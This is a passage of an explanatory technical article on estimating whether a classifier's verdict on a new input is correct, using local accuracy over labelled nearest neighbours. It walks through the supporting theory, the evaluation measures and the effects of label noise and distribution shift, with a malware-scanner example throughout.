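# Estimating whether a classifier is right about a new input from similar labelled examples

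## The question, and the simplest estimate from neighbours

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as malicious and harmless files, photographs and generated images, or true statements and lies. Developers usually summarize its quality by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it labels correctly. But accuracy is an average, and someone who has a single verdict wants to know the chance that it is correct. One family of methods estimates that chance by checking how well the classifier did on stored examples that resemble the new input. The idea goes back at least to the 1990s, when researchers used it to choose which classifier to use for each input, a practice called dynamic classifier selection.

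Call the classifier whose verdict is in question the *detector*, and write it as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a verdict $f(x)$. With $Y$ for the correct label, the detector's *reliability* at $x$ is

$$r(x) = P(f(X) = Y \mid X = x).$$

Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022) use the same definition in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, a review written for medicine. In their hypothetical example, a model outputs a 0.89 probability that a patient has a tumour and so returns the verdict "positive". A separate procedure, outside the model, estimates whether to believe that verdict and gives it a reliability of 0.7.

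If $x$ completely determines the correct label, and the detector always gives the same verdict on $x$, then $r(x)$ is either 0 or 1, never a value like 0.7. Values in between appear when we condition on something coarser than the exact input, i.e. "inputs like this one". Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Local calibration*, say that in general nobody can measure the reliability of one individual prediction. We can measure an average over a small group of similar inputs, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as similar.

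### How a good average hides a bad patch

Suppose a malware scanner has gone through 1,000 files with known labels. (The numbers are invented. A packed file is one whose code stays compressed until it runs, which makes it hard to inspect.)

| Kind of file | Files | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Documents with macros | 100 | 92 | 92% |
| Packed programs | 100 | 48 | 48% |
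| All files | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The scanner is 90% accurate overall, but it is correct on only about half of the packed programs. These make up a tenth of the files and account for 52 of its 100 errors.

The detector's own *confidence*, the score it attaches to its verdict, is usually its highest output probability. This score can be high even when the verdict is wrong, because both come from the same training. If nearly all the packed programs in the training data were harmless, the detector may well have learned to treat packing as a sign of harmlessness. It could then clear a packed virus with a confidence of 0.97. Nicora and colleagues point out more generally that the predicted probability does not account for the algorithm's own biases.

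Good *calibration*, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, doesn't rule this out either. A scanner that reported 0.90 on every file in the table would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 files but badly overconfident on the packed ones. Calibration can also get worse when new data come from a different population. Confidence is still useful, though. In a large comparison on images, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that no published alternative they tested beat plain confidence across a realistic range of failures. Confidence is therefore the baseline, and to improve on it, the neighbours have to add information it lacks.

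### The estimate, step by step

1. Collect *anchors*: stored examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with known correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, none of which went into training the detector.
2. Run the detector on every anchor and record $c_i = 1$ if $f(x_i) = y_i$ and $c_i = 0$ if not.
3. Turn every anchor into an *embedding*, the list of numbers by which a model represents an input, and pick a distance between embeddings. For patient records the list can simply be the measurements. For images or text it usually comes from an inner layer of a neural network.
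4. When a new input $x$ arrives, compute its embedding and find the $k$ anchors nearest to it. Call this set $N_k(x)$.
5. Take the share of those anchors on which the detector was right:

$$\hat r_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} c_i .$$

This is the *local accuracy*. *Dynamic Ensemble Learning for Credit Scoring* (2020) gives the same formula, calls it "overall local accuracy" and credits it to Woods and colleagues (1997). Altmann, Rosen-Zvi and colleagues (2008) describe it another way in *Comparison of Classifier Fusion Methods for Predicting Response to Anti HIV-1 Therapy*. They replace every stored label with "right" or "wrong", then run an ordinary nearest-neighbour method on those new labels.

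The first three steps happen once, so each new input costs one run of the detector and one lookup. Step 3 is where things tend to go wrong. If one measurement runs from 0 to 10,000 and the rest from 0 to 1, the big one decides who is a neighbour of whom, which is why the *Tutorial* of DESlib, a software library for dynamic selection, rescales all measurements first. Rescaling doesn't help if the embedding leaves out what matters. An embedding that ignores packing can hand a packed program ten unpacked neighbours and, with them, a cheerful estimate of 0.9 or 1.0. Cruz, Zakane and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*, report that the whole approach is very sensitive to how the neighbourhood is drawn. (The conditions under which neighbours do carry information are a matter for theory.)

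### Six right out of ten

The scanner flags a new file as malicious. Of the ten nearest anchors, it was right about six, so $\hat r_{10}(x) = 0.60$.

Ten is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion that behaves well when the sample is small, runs between

$$\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2k} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{k} + \frac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{k}}$$

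with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. For six out of ten that gives about 0.31 to 0.83: the detector could be worse than a coin here, or not much below its usual self. The formula also treats the ten anchors as independent draws that share one reliability with the new file. The interval covers the luck of the draw and nothing else, so if the anchors differ from the new file in some way that matters, the real uncertainty is larger.

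We also know that this scanner is right 90% of the time overall. One way to use this is to add ten imaginary neighbours, nine of them right, which makes the estimate $(6+9)/(10+10) = 0.75$. In Bayesian terms, the imaginary neighbours are a Beta(9, 1) prior, and the 95% posterior interval is about 0.54 to 0.91. The weight of ten is a choice, and it matters less when there are more real neighbours. With 100 real neighbours, 60 of them right, the same prior would move the estimate only from 0.60 to 0.63.

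Pulling the estimate up like this is sensible when the low count is due to chance. If the detector were 90% reliable everywhere, about 1.3% of neighbourhoods would still have six or fewer right out of ten. Someone who screens thousands of inputs and looks only at the worst neighbourhoods will meet many of these, and the prior corrects for them. But if the detector really is less reliable on some kinds of input, as in the table, the prior makes the estimate for them too high. The weight given to the prior should depend on how much reliability varies between kinds of input, which one can find out by trying several weights on labelled examples set aside for the purpose.

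Taking more neighbours makes the estimate more precise, but estimating a reliability of 0.60 to within 0.10 either way takes roughly 92 neighbours, and the ninetieth may not resemble the new input much.

### Weights and other refinements

A compromise is to use many neighbours and count the close ones for more. With weights $w_i$ that shrink as the distance $d_i$ grows, for instance $w_i = 1/d_i$,

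$$\hat r_w(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the four anchors that the scanner got wrong lie at distances 0.2, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25, and the six that it got right all lie at 0.5. The wrong ones have weights of 5, 5, 4 and 4, the right ones have weights of 2 each, and the estimate falls from 0.60 to $12/30 = 0.40$. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. A common measure of it, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, gives about 8.5 anchors instead of ten. With steeper weights, one very close anchor could determine the estimate by itself.

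There is little evidence that weighting neighbours by distance improves the estimate. *META-DES* (2018) describes two methods that differ only in this respect. Local Class Accuracy counts all neighbours equally, while Modified Local Accuracy weights them by distance. Cruz and colleagues ran both on 30 datasets. Choosing classifiers by the unweighted method gave a mean accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 77.3% for the weighted one. The experiment scored the classifiers that each method picked, so it is only indirect evidence about the quality of the estimates, but it gives no reason to weight by default.

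Local Class Accuracy is a more useful refinement that counts only the neighbours the scanner assigned to the class it has just predicted for the new file. Suppose that seven of the ten neighbours are malicious and three are harmless, and that the scanner flagged five, four of them correctly, and missed three malicious files. It was right on six of the ten neighbours overall, but on four of the five it flagged. Since it also flagged the new file, 0.80 is the more relevant estimate. That estimate rests on five neighbours, and its Wilson interval is now 0.38 to 0.96.

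The estimate can also use the probabilities that the classifier output for the neighbours, instead of counting each neighbour as right or wrong, so that a narrow mistake lowers the estimate less than a confident one. *Cost-sensitive Hierarchical Clustering for Dynamic Classifier Selection* (2020) describes two methods that do this, called A Priori and A Posteriori. Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan (2024) do much the same in *OCCAM*, a system for assigning queries to cheap or expensive image classifiers. They draw several separate samples of labelled images, find the new image's nearest neighbour in each, and average the probabilities that the classifier gave to those neighbours' correct labels.

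### Why training examples flatter

Step 1 required anchors that the detector had not trained on. The reason is clearest for a detector that memorises, giving every input the label of the closest training example. The closest example to a training input is that input itself, so the detector is always right on its training data (unless two identical inputs carry different labels). Local accuracy computed from training anchors would then be 1.00 everywhere, however bad the detector is on new files. Real detectors memorise less completely, but any flexible model fits its training data better than fresh data, and the gap is likely to be widest where the examples are odd or the labels noisy, which is also where a warning would be most useful.

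Sources differ on whether the anchors should come from the training set. *On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning* (2018) allows either the training set or a separate validation set, and Nicora and colleagues' local fit principle uses accuracy on the nearest training samples. DESlib's tutorial keeps a separate set, but adds that some overlap can help when data are scarce or the classifiers are very simple. That advice is about picking the best of several classifiers, where inflated accuracy estimates do less harm if they are inflated by about the same amount for every classifier. It shouldn't carry over to someone who wants to know whether a classifier with an estimated accuracy of 0.95 is really right 95% of the time.

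Setting aside separate anchors leaves less labelled data for training. Cruz and colleagues used half of each dataset for anchors and a quarter for training. The usual solution is cross-validation, which splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this for each part, so that every example is tested with a model that wasn't trained on it. *No Longer Confidential* estimates confidence in numerical predictions from the errors on neighbouring examples, and offers both cross-validation errors and plain training errors for this.

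However, the verdicts then belong to slightly different models from the one in use. *Speculate-Correct Error Bounds for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2014) shows how to correct for this. The full model's error rate is the reduced model's error rate, minus the proportion of cases where the two models differ and the reduced one is wrong, plus the proportion where they differ and the full one is wrong. If the two rarely differ, the correction is small.

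When the detector is a language model, the problem may go unnoticed, because whoever assembles the anchors often can't find out whether a public dataset was in the model's training text.

### Three kinds of information from the same neighbours

So far we have used the neighbours as a record of where the classifier was right and wrong. The same lookup gives two more numbers, and people often confuse the three.

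| Number | How to compute it | The question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | Share of neighbours on which the detector was right | Does this detector do well on inputs like this? | 0.60 |
| Label agreement | Share of neighbours whose label matches the new verdict | Would the neighbours' labels alone lead to the same verdict? | 0.70 |
| Distance score | For instance, mean distance to the neighbours | Are there any comparable anchors at all? | 0.39 |

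Label agreement doesn't require running the detector on the anchors. It is a second opinion from a very simple classifier, the nearest-neighbour vote, and is only as reliable as that vote is in the region. Cruz and colleagues illustrate a case where it fails. A new input belongs to class 1 but sits near the boundary between the classes, and most of its seven neighbours belong to class 2, so the vote is wrong. One of the available classifiers has a boundary that correctly separates the seven neighbours by class, and it also classifies the new input correctly. Its local accuracy is 1.00, even though most of the neighbours' labels differ from its prediction for the new input.

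They also tested how much this matters by sorting test inputs according to the share of neighbours whose label differed from the input's. Where that share was about 0.7, the seven-neighbour vote was correct about 5% of the time, and the best methods based on local competence were correct more than half the time. The vote can hardly succeed when most neighbours have the other label, so the second figure is the informative one. For inputs whose neighbours mostly shared their label, the simple vote did best.

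A distance score helps us judge how much to trust the other two, but doesn't itself show whether the classifier is right. A mean distance of 0.39 is reassuring if anchors typically lie 0.4 from their own neighbours, but alarming if they typically lie 0.05 from them. Nicora and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Saria and a co-author, call the check on distance the density principle and the check on local accuracy the local fit principle, and recommend using both. In *RelAI*, Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2025) turned these checks into a tool that flags predictions as unreliable. It uses an autoencoder (a network trained to compress inputs and rebuild them) to check density, and a second model serves as a proxy for local performance.

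*Reliable machine learning deployment across domains in electrochemical energy storage materials* (2026) shows the signals agreeing in a favourable case. Porous carbon samples that lay close to many others in the embedding also had neighbours with nearly the same capacitance. These are selected cases, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it. Distance alone is a common score in out-of-distribution detection, a related problem with a different target.

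### How to judge such estimates

We can test a reliability estimate by computing it for a new set of labelled inputs and comparing it with a record of which verdicts were right. Three invented estimates for the 1,000 files show how the usual measures differ. The first gives every file 0.90. The second gives each file the accuracy for its kind (0.95, 0.92 or 0.48). The third gives each file half of its second estimate.

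| Estimate | AUROC | Risk at 90% coverage | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for every file | 0.50 | 10% | 0 | 0.090 |
| Accuracy for the kind | 0.75 | 5.3% | 0 | 0.070 |
| The same, halved | 0.75 | 5.3% | 0.45 | 0.278 |

**AUROC** here is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Chance level is 0.5. This is different from the detector's AUROC at telling malicious files from harmless ones. It depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving them all changes nothing. It also doesn't measure how many errors the detector makes. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that changes the detector can therefore raise its own AUROC by adding easily spotted errors. Neighbour estimates don't change the detector, so this problem mostly doesn't affect them.

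The **risk-coverage curve** shows how useful an estimate is for deciding which verdicts to accept. *Coverage* is the share of verdicts accepted because their estimates are above some threshold, and *risk* is the error rate among them. Moving the threshold traces the curve. Setting aside the 100 packed programs leaves 900 verdicts with 48 errors, so the risk drops from 10% to 5.3%. People often compare estimates by the area under the curve, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found a fault in this measure in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. At low coverage so few verdicts are accepted that one error near the top of the ranking has a very large effect on the area. In one of their comparisons, on a standard set of small images, the area was better for a score that went with both lower accuracy and worse ranking, because of a handful of very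 confident errors, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

Their replacement divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. The area under that curve is

$$(1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the detector's accuracy. For the scanner it comes to 0.050 with the constant estimate and 0.028 with the accuracy for each kind. (Lower is better, and a perfect ranking would reach 0.005.) The change is not cosmetic: on five of six datasets it altered which three methods came out on top.

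**Calibration error** is the average gap between the mean estimate and the observed share of right verdicts, computed over inputs grouped by stated estimate and weighted by group size. The constant estimate 0.90 has zero calibration error but is useless for sorting right verdicts from wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues argue that anyone who only wants to send the worst 20% of cases to a human needs a good ranking and a threshold set on validation data, but not calibration. A person who uses an estimate such as 0.75 to decide what to do does need calibration.

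The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It reflects both ranking and calibration, which is convenient for a single figure, but a poor score doesn't show which of the two is at fault. It can also make a real gain look small, since a drop from only 0.090 to 0.070 can correspond to halving the risk by giving up a tenth of the verdicts.

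Ties and rounding can skew a comparison between neighbours and confidence. With $k = 10$, an unweighted local accuracy can take only eleven values, so ties are common, and Jaeger and colleagues found existing code for the risk-coverage curve that in effect broke them at random. Rounding hurts confidence because large networks often output probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, which loses the ranking among those cases. A neighbour method may therefore beat confidence only because of the rounding. For one image model, storing the numbers at 64-bit precision instead of the usual 32-bit raised the AUROC of plain confidence from 0.86 to 0.95.

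## What theory says about when neighbours are informative

Local accuracy can differ from the detector's true reliability on a new input for two reasons. There are few neighbours, so chance affects the estimate, and they differ from the new input, so the detector may do better or worse on them. Both errors can be bounded mathematically, but only the bound on the error from chance holds without assumptions about how the detector behaves between anchors.

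### The two parts of the error

Write $\bar r_k(x)$ for the average of the true reliabilities $r(x_i)$ at the $k$ nearest anchors. Then

$$\hat r_k(x) - r(x) = \underbrace{\hat r_k(x) - \bar r_k(x)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\bar r_k(x) - r(x)}_{\text{bias}} .$$

Each recorded $c_i$ equals 1 with probability $r(x_i)$. If the anchors are independent draws, we can apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent, bounded numbers strays from its expected value. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

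$$|\hat r_k(x) - \bar r_k(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}} .$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 0.14 with $k = 100$ and 0.43 with $k = 10$. Quadrupling $k$ halves it. The Wilson interval for six out of ten was narrower because Hoeffding's bound is looser.

The bias needs an assumption. The usual one is that reliability changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so that $|r(x_i) - r(x)| \le L d_i$. Averaging over the neighbours, the bias is at most $L$ times their mean distance $\bar d_k$, and altogether

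$$|\hat r_k(x) - r(x)| \le L\,\bar d_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}} .$$

Raising $k$ shrinks the second term, but the extra neighbours are further from the input, so the first term grows. For example, suppose 10,000 anchors are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, and the new input is at the centre. Let distance be the largest difference in any one coordinate, and let $L = 1$, so that reliability could at most go from 0 to 1 across the whole cube.

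| $k$ | Sampling error | Bias, 2 dimensions | Total | Bias, 10 dimensions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

All the figures are upper limits, and the totals are calculated from unrounded terms. In two dimensions, using about 400 neighbours gives an estimate of reliability within 0.13 of the true value. In ten dimensions, no choice of $k$ brings the upper limit on the error below about 0.40, which is close to useless. The actual error may be much smaller, because reliability can rise on one side of the new input and fall on the other so that the two effects cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

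The assumption also fails predictably at the detector's decision boundary. Suppose 80% of the files on both sides of some part of the boundary are malicious. The detector is right 80% of the time on the side where it flags files and 20% of the time on the side where it clears them. Its reliability therefore jumps from 0.8 to 0.2 at the boundary, even if the chance that a file is malicious changes gradually, and no finite $L$ can bound that change. Local Class Accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only the neighbours that received the same verdict as the new input. I think this is a better reason to use it than its benchmark scores.

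### Guarantees for a single input

Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, split the error in the same way and turn it into a recipe. Their theorem covers the neighbours' average of any bounded label, so it covers local accuracy once "right" and "wrong" replace the labels. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. Let $h$ be a distance within which reliability changes by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn anchor falls within $h$ of the new input. Then the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

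$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4}{\delta} \;\le\; k \;\le\; \frac{np}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \ge \frac{8}{p}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} .$$

The lower limit on $k$ makes it large enough to average out chance variation, and the upper limit keeps all $k$ neighbours within $h$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ we need at least 877 neighbours, so on average at least 1,754 anchors must lie within $h$. In the cube above, where $h = 0.05$, that requires about 175,000 anchors in two dimensions and 17.5 trillion in ten. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the constants are generous, so the growth from two dimensions to ten matters more than the exact counts.

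A weaker result holds when $L$ is unknown. If the average reliability over a ball around the new input approaches the reliability at its centre as the ball shrinks, then a suitable $h$ exists, but its size is unknown. Chen and Shah admit that the theory is hard to use because smoothness constants are hard to estimate on real data, and they find clusters more practical. If the data fall into well-separated groups and the label depends on the group, neighbours are informative when most of them come from the same group as the new input. One can often check this by looking at the neighbours. For the scanner, this would mean checking whether the neighbours of packed programs are also packed.

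The guarantee is weakest where data are sparse. An input far out in the tail of a bell curve still has $k$ nearest neighbours, but they may all be far from it, closer to the middle. One alternative is to use every anchor within a fixed radius and give no estimate if there are none. Chen and Shah note that Alhazen's *Book of Optics*, from the early 11th century, already describes recognising an object by its closest stored match, with the option to reject an object too unlike all of them.

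Probability mass may be a better scale than distance for measuring smoothness. The $k$ nearest neighbours fill a ball that contains about $k/n$ of the total probability mass. In *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014) argue that the variation in label probabilities within that ball matters, whatever the ball's width. In a crowded region the ball is small, so the label probabilities can change quickly with distance and still vary little within it.

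Their main theorem is about the vote among the neighbours' labels, so it bears on label agreement more than on local accuracy. They compare the vote with the best possible classifier, which knows the true label probabilities and always picks the likelier label. An input belongs to what they call the effective boundary unless the balls around it, up to one holding slightly more than $k/n$ of the probability, all favour the correct side of one half by a margin of roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$. With probability $1-\delta$, the vote differs from the best classifier on at most a share $\delta$ of inputs plus the share in the effective boundary. With 10,000 anchors, $k = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the largest ball holds 1.6% of the probability and the margin is 0.19. So the vote is safe where the likelier label makes up at least 69% of each such ball. (The trust score, a measure of label agreement, has a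 theorem of its own in a similar spirit.)

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta also prove that the vote's expected error rate is at least a constant times the share of inputs that lack such a margin. This makes label agreement less useful as a warning, because it is most dependable well away from the boundary between the classes, where a decent detector is usually right anyway. Estimating local accuracy is harder than predicting the label by vote, because the estimate must distinguish levels such as 0.95 and 0.75, while the vote only needs to fall on the correct side of one half.

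### Dimension, distance concentration and hubs

In the cube, the probability within distance $r$ of an input grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, so the radius that holds the $k$ nearest of $n$ anchors grows roughly as $(k/n)^{1/d}$. A neighbourhood that holds 1% of the anchors spans 1% of the range in one dimension, 10% in two, 63% in ten and about 95% in a hundred, where the nearest anchors are not much closer than the rest. Halving the radius with $k$ unchanged takes $2^d$ times as many anchors, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. If we choose the best $k$ each time, halving the limit on the total error takes $2^{d+2}$ times as many, which is 16 times in two dimensions and 4,096 times in ten.

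The $d$ in these formulas is the dimension of the region that the inputs occupy, which can be much smaller than the length of the embedding. If a model represents each input by 768 numbers, but the inputs all lie near a curved five-dimensional surface, neighbours behave as they would in five dimensions. This is presumably why neighbour methods work on images and text.

A second effect of high dimension is *distance concentration*, in which all distances become nearly equal. Suppose the coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we use straight-line distance. The squared distance between two random inputs averages $d/6$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{7d/180}$, so the spread shrinks relative to the average as $d$ grows. In two dimensions, the nearest of 10,000 anchors lies at about a hundredth of the average distance. In 1,000 dimensions, the average distance is about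 12.9, and the nearest anchor is only about 7% closer. Weighting neighbours by $1/d_i$ then changes almost nothing, and a little noise in the measurements can reorder the whole list of neighbours.

Concentration also produces *hubs*, which are anchors that are among the nearest neighbours of very many inputs. An anchor near the centre of the data is slightly closer to everything than an anchor at the edge. This hardly matters in two dimensions, where distances differ a lot for other reasons. But in the 1,000-dimensional example, by my calculation, an anchor only 3% closer to the centre than usual appears in about six times as many ten-neighbour lists as the average anchor. If a hub has a wrong label, the mistake affects the estimate for every input whose list includes that hub.

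Hubs are easy to find by listing the $k$ nearest neighbours of every anchor among the other anchors and counting how often each anchor appears. The average count is exactly $k$, so anchors with counts many times $k$ are hubs. A common remedy is to divide the distance to each anchor by the typical distance between that anchor and its own neighbours, which removes the advantage of a central position. Real embeddings are usually less extreme than independent uniform coordinates, because they contain clusters and their coordinates are related.

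### When the embedding merges right and wrong

More anchors cannot repair a bad embedding. Neighbour methods have access only to the embedding $\varphi(x)$ of an input $x$, so as anchors become plentiful the estimate approaches

$$P\big(f(X) = Y \mid \varphi(X) = \varphi(x)\big),$$

the average reliability over all inputs that share the embedding. Take the scanner from the earlier table and an embedding that leaves out packing, so that packed and ordinary programs lie thoroughly mixed. The scanner was right on 808 of those 900 programs. Every program therefore gets an estimate near 0.90, packed ones included, though the scanner is right on only 48% of them. With a million anchors the sampling error all but disappears and the nearest anchors lie extremely close, so a distance score gives no warning either.

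Some pooling of similar inputs is necessary, because without it there would usually be no reliability between 0 and 1 to estimate. Pooling does harm when it combines inputs that the detector handles well with inputs that it handles badly. This makes it risky to find neighbours using one of the detector's own inner layers. If the detector confuses packed viruses with harmless packed programs because its inner layers represent them almost identically, neighbours found in those layers can show that it is unreliable on packed programs, but not which of its verdicts on them are wrong.

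A rough check, using only the anchors, is to pair each one with its nearest neighbour and count how often the detector was right on one and wrong on the other. For a detector with 90% accuracy, random pairs differ in this way 18% of the time. If close pairs differ about as often, either the embedding contains little information about where the detector fails or the anchors are too sparse to reveal it. Even an embedding that perfectly separated the scanner's three kinds of file would only lower the figure to 14%, so detecting the drop takes thousands of pairs.

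Another approach compares a point's neighbours across several embedding models. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023) observe that two embeddings can assign completely different numbers to an input and still support the same predictions, for instance if one is a rotated copy of the other. They therefore compare lists of neighbours rather than the numbers themselves. Their example is a picture of a fox that one model places next to a dog and another next to a cat. Each model finds a close neighbour, so the distances look normal and only the disagreement between the lists reveals a problem.

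Their score, called neighbourhood consistency, measures how much a test image's 100 nearest neighbours overlap between the embeddings of each pair of models. The overlap can be calculated, for example, as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list, so two lists with 50 neighbours in common score $50/150$, about 0.33. A bound supports the score. If some reference point stays within $\epsilon$ of the test point in every embedding, the variance of the models' predictions at the test point is at most $(\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon + \sigma)^2$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions at the reference point and $L$ limits how fast the predictions change, so this result also relies on smoothness.

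Park and colleagues trained ten models for each combination of three training methods, two network sizes and two standard sets of small images, with 5,000 reference images. They then fitted simple classifiers on top and used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to test how well neighbourhood consistency predicted the classifiers' performance on each image. When the images came from the same dataset as the training data, neighbourhood consistency had a $\tau$ of 0.17 to 0.37 with the quality of the predictions. Ignoring ties, it put 59% to 68% of pairs of images in the right order. Closeness to the nearest reference image had a $\tau$ of −0.16 to 0.34. It did slightly better than neighbourhood consistency in one combination, but for one training method its $\tau$ was mostly negative, meaning that images closer to the reference set tended to get worse predictions.

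This is useful evidence that closeness in a single embedding can be an accident of that embedding. However, the correlations are modest, and the target is performance averaged over many classification tasks, whereas someone with a malware scanner cares about one detector. The method also can't detect an omission that all the models share. If none of the ten models represents packing, they can still agree on the neighbours of a packed program, and the score will be high. Someone with only one model can make slightly altered copies by adding random noise to its parameters, as Park and colleagues also do with fair results, but these copies seem even more likely to share an omission.

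### Wrong labels on the anchors

So far the anchors' labels were correct. Suppose now that there are two classes and that each label is wrong with probability $\rho$, independently of everything else. The detector's verdict matches the recorded label if both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement is

$$r(1-\rho) + (1-r)\rho = r(1-2\rho) + \rho .$$

At $\rho = 0.1$, a true reliability of 0.95 appears as 0.86, while 0.50 still appears as 0.50. Adding neighbours doesn't correct this, because the formula gives the value the estimate converges to. The estimates keep their order, but the gaps between them shrink to 80% of their true size, so it takes about 1.6 times as many neighbours to tell two regions apart.

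If we know the flip rate $\rho$, we can invert the formula to get the reliability, $r = (\text{observed} - \rho)/(1-2\rho)$. A wrong value of $\rho$ can give an impossible reliability. If the true flip rate is 0.05, a region with reliability 0.95 shows an agreement of 0.905, and correcting with $\rho = 0.1$ gives 1.006.

Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, use a more general version of the formula, with separate flip rates for the two classes. They prove that with equal flip rates below one half, a vote among many neighbours still approaches the best possible classifier, and at the same rate as with clean labels. With a single neighbour, however, the error rate tends to 10% if the classes are perfectly separable and 10% of labels are wrong. These results concern only the majority label, although neighbour methods are sometimes called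 robust to label noise because of them. The noise moves probabilities towards one half but not past it, so it doesn't change which label should win the vote, but it does distort estimates of reliability.

Unequal flip rates do more damage. Suppose the labellers missed a fifth of the malicious files among the anchors and made no other mistakes. Where the scanner flags files, the observed agreement is $0.8r$, so an $r$ of 0.95 appears as 0.76. Where it clears them, the agreement is $r + 0.2(1-r)$, so an $r$ of 0.50 appears as 0.60. The scanner's alarms therefore look less reliable than they are, and its all-clears look more reliable, which is probably the more dangerous error.

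In practice the rate of wrong labels also depends on the input, since odd files are harder for people to label too. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, let this rate vary with both the input and its true class. They find that the more likely label at each input stays the more likely one if the rate there is the same for both classes and below one half. In a simulation with 30% of labels flipped, the neighbour vote still performed fairly well, especially with plenty of data.

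All these formulas assume that, for inputs of a given kind and class, the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's mistakes. This is often false. If the labels came from another scanner with the same weaknesses as the detector, both will tend to be wrong on the same inputs, and the observed agreement can exceed the true reliability. If the labels are copies of the detector's verdicts, measured local accuracy is 1.00 everywhere.

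### Covariate shift and concept change

New inputs may also come from a different time or place than the anchors. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input doesn't, so for a fixed detector, $r(x)$ stays the same at every $x$. If the share of packed programs among the scanner's files rises from 10% to 40% at the expense of ordinary programs, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, but its accuracy on each kind of file is unchanged. Separate estimates for each kind therefore remain correct, unlike a single overall average.

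The drawback is that anchors may be sparse where the new inputs fall. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) measures this with a number $\gamma$, the transfer exponent. Roughly, if a ball of radius $r$ around a typical new input has probability $q$ under the new distribution, it has probability at least a constant times $q\,r^{\gamma}$ under the old one. When new inputs are at most ten times as common in any region as the old data were, $\gamma$ is 0, and the shift is no worse than reducing the number of anchors by a constant factor. When new inputs fall where the old data never did, $\gamma$ is infinite.

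In between, $\gamma$ acts like extra dimensions. If the new inputs fill $d$ dimensions evenly, the neighbours' radius grows at worst as $(k/n)^{1/(d+\gamma)}$. With $d = 2$ and 1% of the anchors as neighbours, going from $\gamma = 0$ to $\gamma = 3$ widens that radius from about 0.1 to 0.4, and a distance score will rise accordingly. Kpotufe and Martinet also point out that the measure isn't symmetric, since a broad collection of anchors can serve a narrow stream of new inputs but a narrow collection may be worthless for a broad stream.

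*Concept change* is the nastier case, since the correct label changes for inputs that look the same. Say that a packing tool used to be popular with honest software firms, and malware writers have since adopted it. New files packed with it lie as close to the old anchors as ever, so the distance score stays low. The scanner was right to clear the old ones, so local accuracy stays high. Both numbers are now wrong, and no calculation on the old anchors can reveal it. Only fresh labels can, which is why anyone who relies on such estimates should keep labelling a small random sample of new inputs and compare the outcomes with the estimates. (Malware drift in the field tends to mix the two kinds of change.)

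Whether a change acts as covariate shift or concept change depends partly on the embedding. When the share of packed programs rises, as above, the change is covariate shift in terms of the files themselves. But under the earlier embedding that leaves out packing, ordinary and packed programs still share their embeddings, and the scanner's accuracy on that mixture falls from 90% to 74%. The estimate of 0.90 is then out of date even though the distances have not changed, just as under concept change.

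### Why no guarantee covers every input

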